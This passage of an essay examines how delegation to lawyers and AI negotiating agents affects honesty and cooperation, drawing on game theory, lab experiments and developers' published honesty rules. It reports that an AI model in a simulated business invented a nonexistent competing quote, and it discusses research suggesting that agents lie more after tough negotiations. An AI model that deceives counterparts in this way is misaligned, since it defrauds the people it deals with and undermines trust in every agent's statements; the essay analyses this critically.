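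If both disclose everything, the judge gives each of them $50. If both hide, the judge still divides the money equally, but each has spent $15 and keeps only $35. If only Able hides, he gets $70, while Baker is awarded $30 and keeps $15. Each therefore does better by hiding, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both hide and get $35 each when they could have had $50 by disclosing.

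A contract to disclose everything would solve the problem if a court could enforce it, but a judge seldom knows enough about either side's files to tell what is missing. Able and Baker will probably never sue each other again, so neither has a reputation with the other to protect.

But their lawyers may meet again many times. Gilson and Mnookin add a stage before the lawsuit in which each client hires either a lawyer known for cooperating or a "gladiator", and reveals the choice. A client who hired a cooperative lawyer can switch at no cost if the other client hired a gladiator. Once the lawsuit begins, neither client can change lawyers.

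Able now risks nothing by starting with a cooperative lawyer. If Baker does the same, each gets $50. If Baker hires a gladiator, Able hires one too and gets the $35 he would have had anyway. Neither of them can get $70 any more, so both have reason to choose cooperative lawyers.

The lawyers keep to this because clients pay more for a cooperative lawyer, and one who cheats loses that premium. The arrangement holds as long as losing it costs him more than any client would pay him to cheat. The opposing lawyer knows the case well and only has to notice the cheating and tell colleagues, not prove it in court. Gilson and Mnookin call such misconduct observable, even when it isn't verifiable.

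Their cooperative lawyer volunteers harmful facts, which is more than honesty requires. But clients hire him on the understanding that he will, and in that sense he has a reputation for keeping his word.

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea with 86 Harvard law students. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and the third mixed the two as the student specified. The cooperative agent was chosen by 7 of 40 students without the hiring stage and 35 of 46 with it.

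Nine of those 35 faced a less cooperative agent, and all nine switched. That left 13 of the 23 pairs with a cooperative agent on both sides. Croson and Mnookin report that 80% of moves were cooperative, but this figure counts the students' first choices. After the switches it was about 64%, still well above the 39% without the hiring stage. The agents were certain to behave as described, so the experiment shows that clients would use such reputations if they could rely on them, but not that real lawyers can maintain them.

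### What breaks the promise

Able could hire a cooperative lawyer, collect Baker's documents and then replace that lawyer with a gladiator. Gilson and Mnookin think this is usually discouraged by the expense of teaching a new lawyer the case, which grows as the case goes on.

A large client is a more serious danger, because a lawyer who depends on one client may sacrifice his reputation to keep it. Gilson and Mnookin mention a law firm that reportedly earned 60% to 70% of its revenue from a leasing company whose fraud it failed to uncover. A big firm with many clients can more easily refuse a client's demands, and it has reason to watch its lawyers, since one lawyer who cheats damages the whole firm's reputation. But if the firm pays its lawyers by the hours they bill, each still gains from a long fight.

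Two lawyers might also quietly prolong a dispute for the fees. This can be hard to detect because each client relies on his own lawyer to notice misconduct. Schelling pointed out a related problem to Gilson and Mnookin. If Baker has hired a gladiator, Able's cooperative lawyer will lose the work by telling Able.

Some clients don't want cooperation. In the 1970s, New York law capped interest on damages before judgment at 6% a year, while market interest rates reached 21.5% by the end of 1980. At those rates, a company that owed $1 million could gain as much as $155,000 from a year's delay, before legal fees. It would want a combative lawyer even if it knew the other side would hire one too.

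To see whether lawyers have such reputations, Gilson and Mnookin arranged detailed interviews with five Northern California divorce specialists who belonged to the same professional academy. The five largely agreed about which colleagues were cooperative and which were gladiators. The cooperative lawyers exchanged documents informally with lawyers they trusted, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. One sent clients elsewhere if they wanted "to disembowel the adverse party".

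Five interviews are only suggestive, and these lawyers were an elite who dealt with each other repeatedly. Gilson and Mnookin don't claim that most divorce lawyers are cooperative, so their account fits with Schneider's finding that family lawyers seemed more adversarial than other lawyers. They also heard that divorce practice was more combative in Los Angeles and New York, where it is harder for lawyers to know everyone they face.

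### Letting someone else make the hard offer

A principal may instead want a delegate who will demand more than she would dare to. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) studied this with the ultimatum game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or could choose to.

In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that the gain arose because responders could no longer blame the proposer for an unfair offer, or were reluctant to punish the delegate. Responders could have worked out who was responsible, though, because the proposers had openly paid their delegates to make low offers. Schelling's argument about commitment doesn't explain the gain, because an ultimatum is final whoever delivers it.

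Responders, by contrast, got less when they used a delegate without the proposer seeing it. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to a belief that delegates are readier to accept tough offers. The same belief could easily work against a software agent. Someone who assumes that a program can't be insulted may open with $62 for the bicycle, at least until the agent has a visible record of refusing such offers.

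Sutan and Vranceanu let proposers lie about who had decided how to divide 200 units. A proposer could decide himself or leave the choice to a delegate. If he decided himself and admitted it, he had to offer the responder 80 and kept 120. If he decided himself but blamed the delegate, he offered 30 and kept 160, and the delegate received 10 for taking the blame.

Many proposers told this lie, and many delegates went along with it, but a fifth refused. Responders accepted poor offers most often in the version where delegates could refuse, perhaps because a claim of delegation was more believable when the supposed delegate had been free not to support it. If so, an agent that refuses to back up a lie can make its principal's hard but genuine offer easier to accept.

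### What people ask software to do

In Project Deal, some participants wanted an aggressive agent and others a friendly one. Researchers have studied whether people generally want software to act more kindly or more harshly than they would themselves.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, found that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. The usual explanation is that writing instructions in advance makes people think about fairness in general terms, whereas someone in the middle of a negotiation reacts to the latest offer.

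Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, found almost the reverse for deception. They asked participants which tactics they would endorse. According to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), the list separated tough bargaining from outright lies, and also included withholding information, feigned anger and appeals to sympathy. Participants who thought their answers would program an agent were more willing to endorse deception than those who thought they were describing their own preferences. The difference was clearest among inexperienced negotiators, since experienced ones were comfortable with questionable tactics either way.

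Both findings may be right, because people can want a fair division without wanting a truthful negotiation. A seller might want to split the surplus evenly and still tell her agent to invent a rival buyer, because she expects the other side to lie too.

In a second study, Mell and colleagues found that people whose past negotiations had gone badly endorsed more deception. Because this was only a correlation, they ran an experiment. Participants first chose tactics for an agent that would later bargain for real money on their behalf. They then negotiated once against an agent whose behaviour the researchers controlled, and could revise their instructions afterwards. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to have their own agent lie and manipulate emotions. An earlier paper, *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), also found that negotiating experience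 changed the tactics people endorsed.

So a single encounter with toughness made people more willing to lie. Their behavior would not affect their reputation in later negotiations, which may have made lying seem less risky. But if the effect carries over to markets, counterparts will lie more to an agent known for toughness than to other agents, and its principal will have to discount what they say about their own limits.

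In a summary for the British Psychological Society, Young quotes the researchers' warning to developers that shying away from deception "could lead to unsatisfied users", and reports their suggestion that agents should become more deceptive after a tough negotiation. This advice concerns what users want, and the experiment was not designed to show that lying earns them more. A user may be pleased with an agent that bluffs and not know that some buyers stopped replying because of it.

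### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, a long statement of how it wants its models to behave. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or misleading selections of true facts. Claude may openly decline to answer a question. Anthropic stops just short of an absolute ban on dishonesty.

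In the bicycle sale, these rules leave Claude plenty of room to be firm. It could ask for $90, decline to reveal the $60 limit and turn down every offer below $90. But it could not invent another buyer, and it could not call $90 the final price if it had instructions to accept $75. A seller who wanted Claude to call $90 final would have to give it a real $90 floor and risk losing the sale.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, said that by default the assistant should not mislead the user, either by making false statements or by withholding something important. A person whose agent runs on such a model can expect it to tell her the truth about what it did for her. But because the rule was about misleading the user, it doesn't settle what the agent may tell a buyer. A separate rule against illegal conduct would prohibit fraud, though many bluffs about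 price are legal.

A developer's published rules state how it wants a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. In Andon Labs' simulated business, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a competing quote that didn't exist. A counterpart deciding whether to believe an agent should therefore give more weight to the model's past behavior than to its developer's rules.

### Honesty that the user can't switch off

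If a developer managed to make every copy of its model honest, whatever the user asked, a principal could choose only how tough her agent was. She could set the price floor, decide when to walk away and tell the agent what to keep private, but she could not make it lie.

She might then lose out to people whose agents can lie, unless counterparts can tell the agents apart. If they can, they will find her agent's statements easier to believe, because they know she couldn't have ordered a false one.

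Suppose a dealer will always pay $60 for the bicycle, and in one week out of four somebody else offers $85. The next buyer values it at $100 and will either pay $90 or offer $75. As in the first bicycle example, he pays $90 only if he is more than 60% sure that the seller would refuse $75. She would refuse it if she had the $85 offer and accept it otherwise. An honest agent mentions an $85 offer only when there is one, while a lying agent mentions one every week.

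If half of all agents are honest and the buyer can't tell which, then in 200 sales he hears about an $85 offer 125 times, and it exists in 50 of them. That is 40%, so he offers $75 to everyone. If nine agents in ten are honest, the claim is true 77% of the time, and he pays $90 whenever he hears it. If he knows which agents are honest, he believes those and ignores the rest. The average prices are:

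| Can the buyer tell which agents are honest? | Share of honest agents | Seller with an honest agent | Seller with a lying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | $78.75 | $77.50 |
| No | Half | $77.50 | $77.50 |
| No | Nine in ten | $78.75 | $90.00 |

The objection is correct in the last case. When most agents are honest and nobody can tell which ones are lying, a liar gets $11.25 more per sale, because the other agents' honesty makes the lie believable. Users would then have a reason to switch to lying agents. Once the honest share fell below about 78%, buyers would stop believing the claim and the advantage would disappear.

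When buyers can identify honest agents, the honest seller gains only $1.25, because being believed helps her only in weeks when she has a good offer to report. The gain would be larger for a seller who often has strong alternatives and zero for one who never does.

So the reply depends on Gilson and Mnookin's first assumption, that each side knows whom the other has hired. A lawyer's name appears on the court papers, but an online listing usually gives the seller's name, and any program can claim to run on an honest model. A marketplace or developer would need a way to confirm which model wrote a message, and that the user didn't type it herself.

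Even then, an honest agent can pass on false information. If the seller falsely tells her agent that she paid $88 for the bicycle, the agent may repeat this in good faith. The developer's rule gives the buyer more reason to trust claims the agent can check itself, such as whether another buyer's offer is in the inbox.

Large clients can also put pressure on developers. A developer with millions of subscribers resembles a big law firm, since no single user can threaten it by leaving. But a business customer that ran its entire refund desk on the model might pay enough to ask for an exception to the developer's honesty rules. If other customers learned that exceptions were available, they would have less reason to believe any of the developer's agents.

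Changing an agent's instructions raises the same problem as changing lawyers, but without the expense. Suppose an agent truthfully writes that it has orders not to go below $90. An hour later the seller lowers the minimum to $75, and the agent truthfully offers the new price. A buyer who paid $90 in the first hour was still misled about how firm that price was. A developer could prevent this by letting the seller lock the minimum until the sale ends and having the agent tell buyers whether the minimum is locked.
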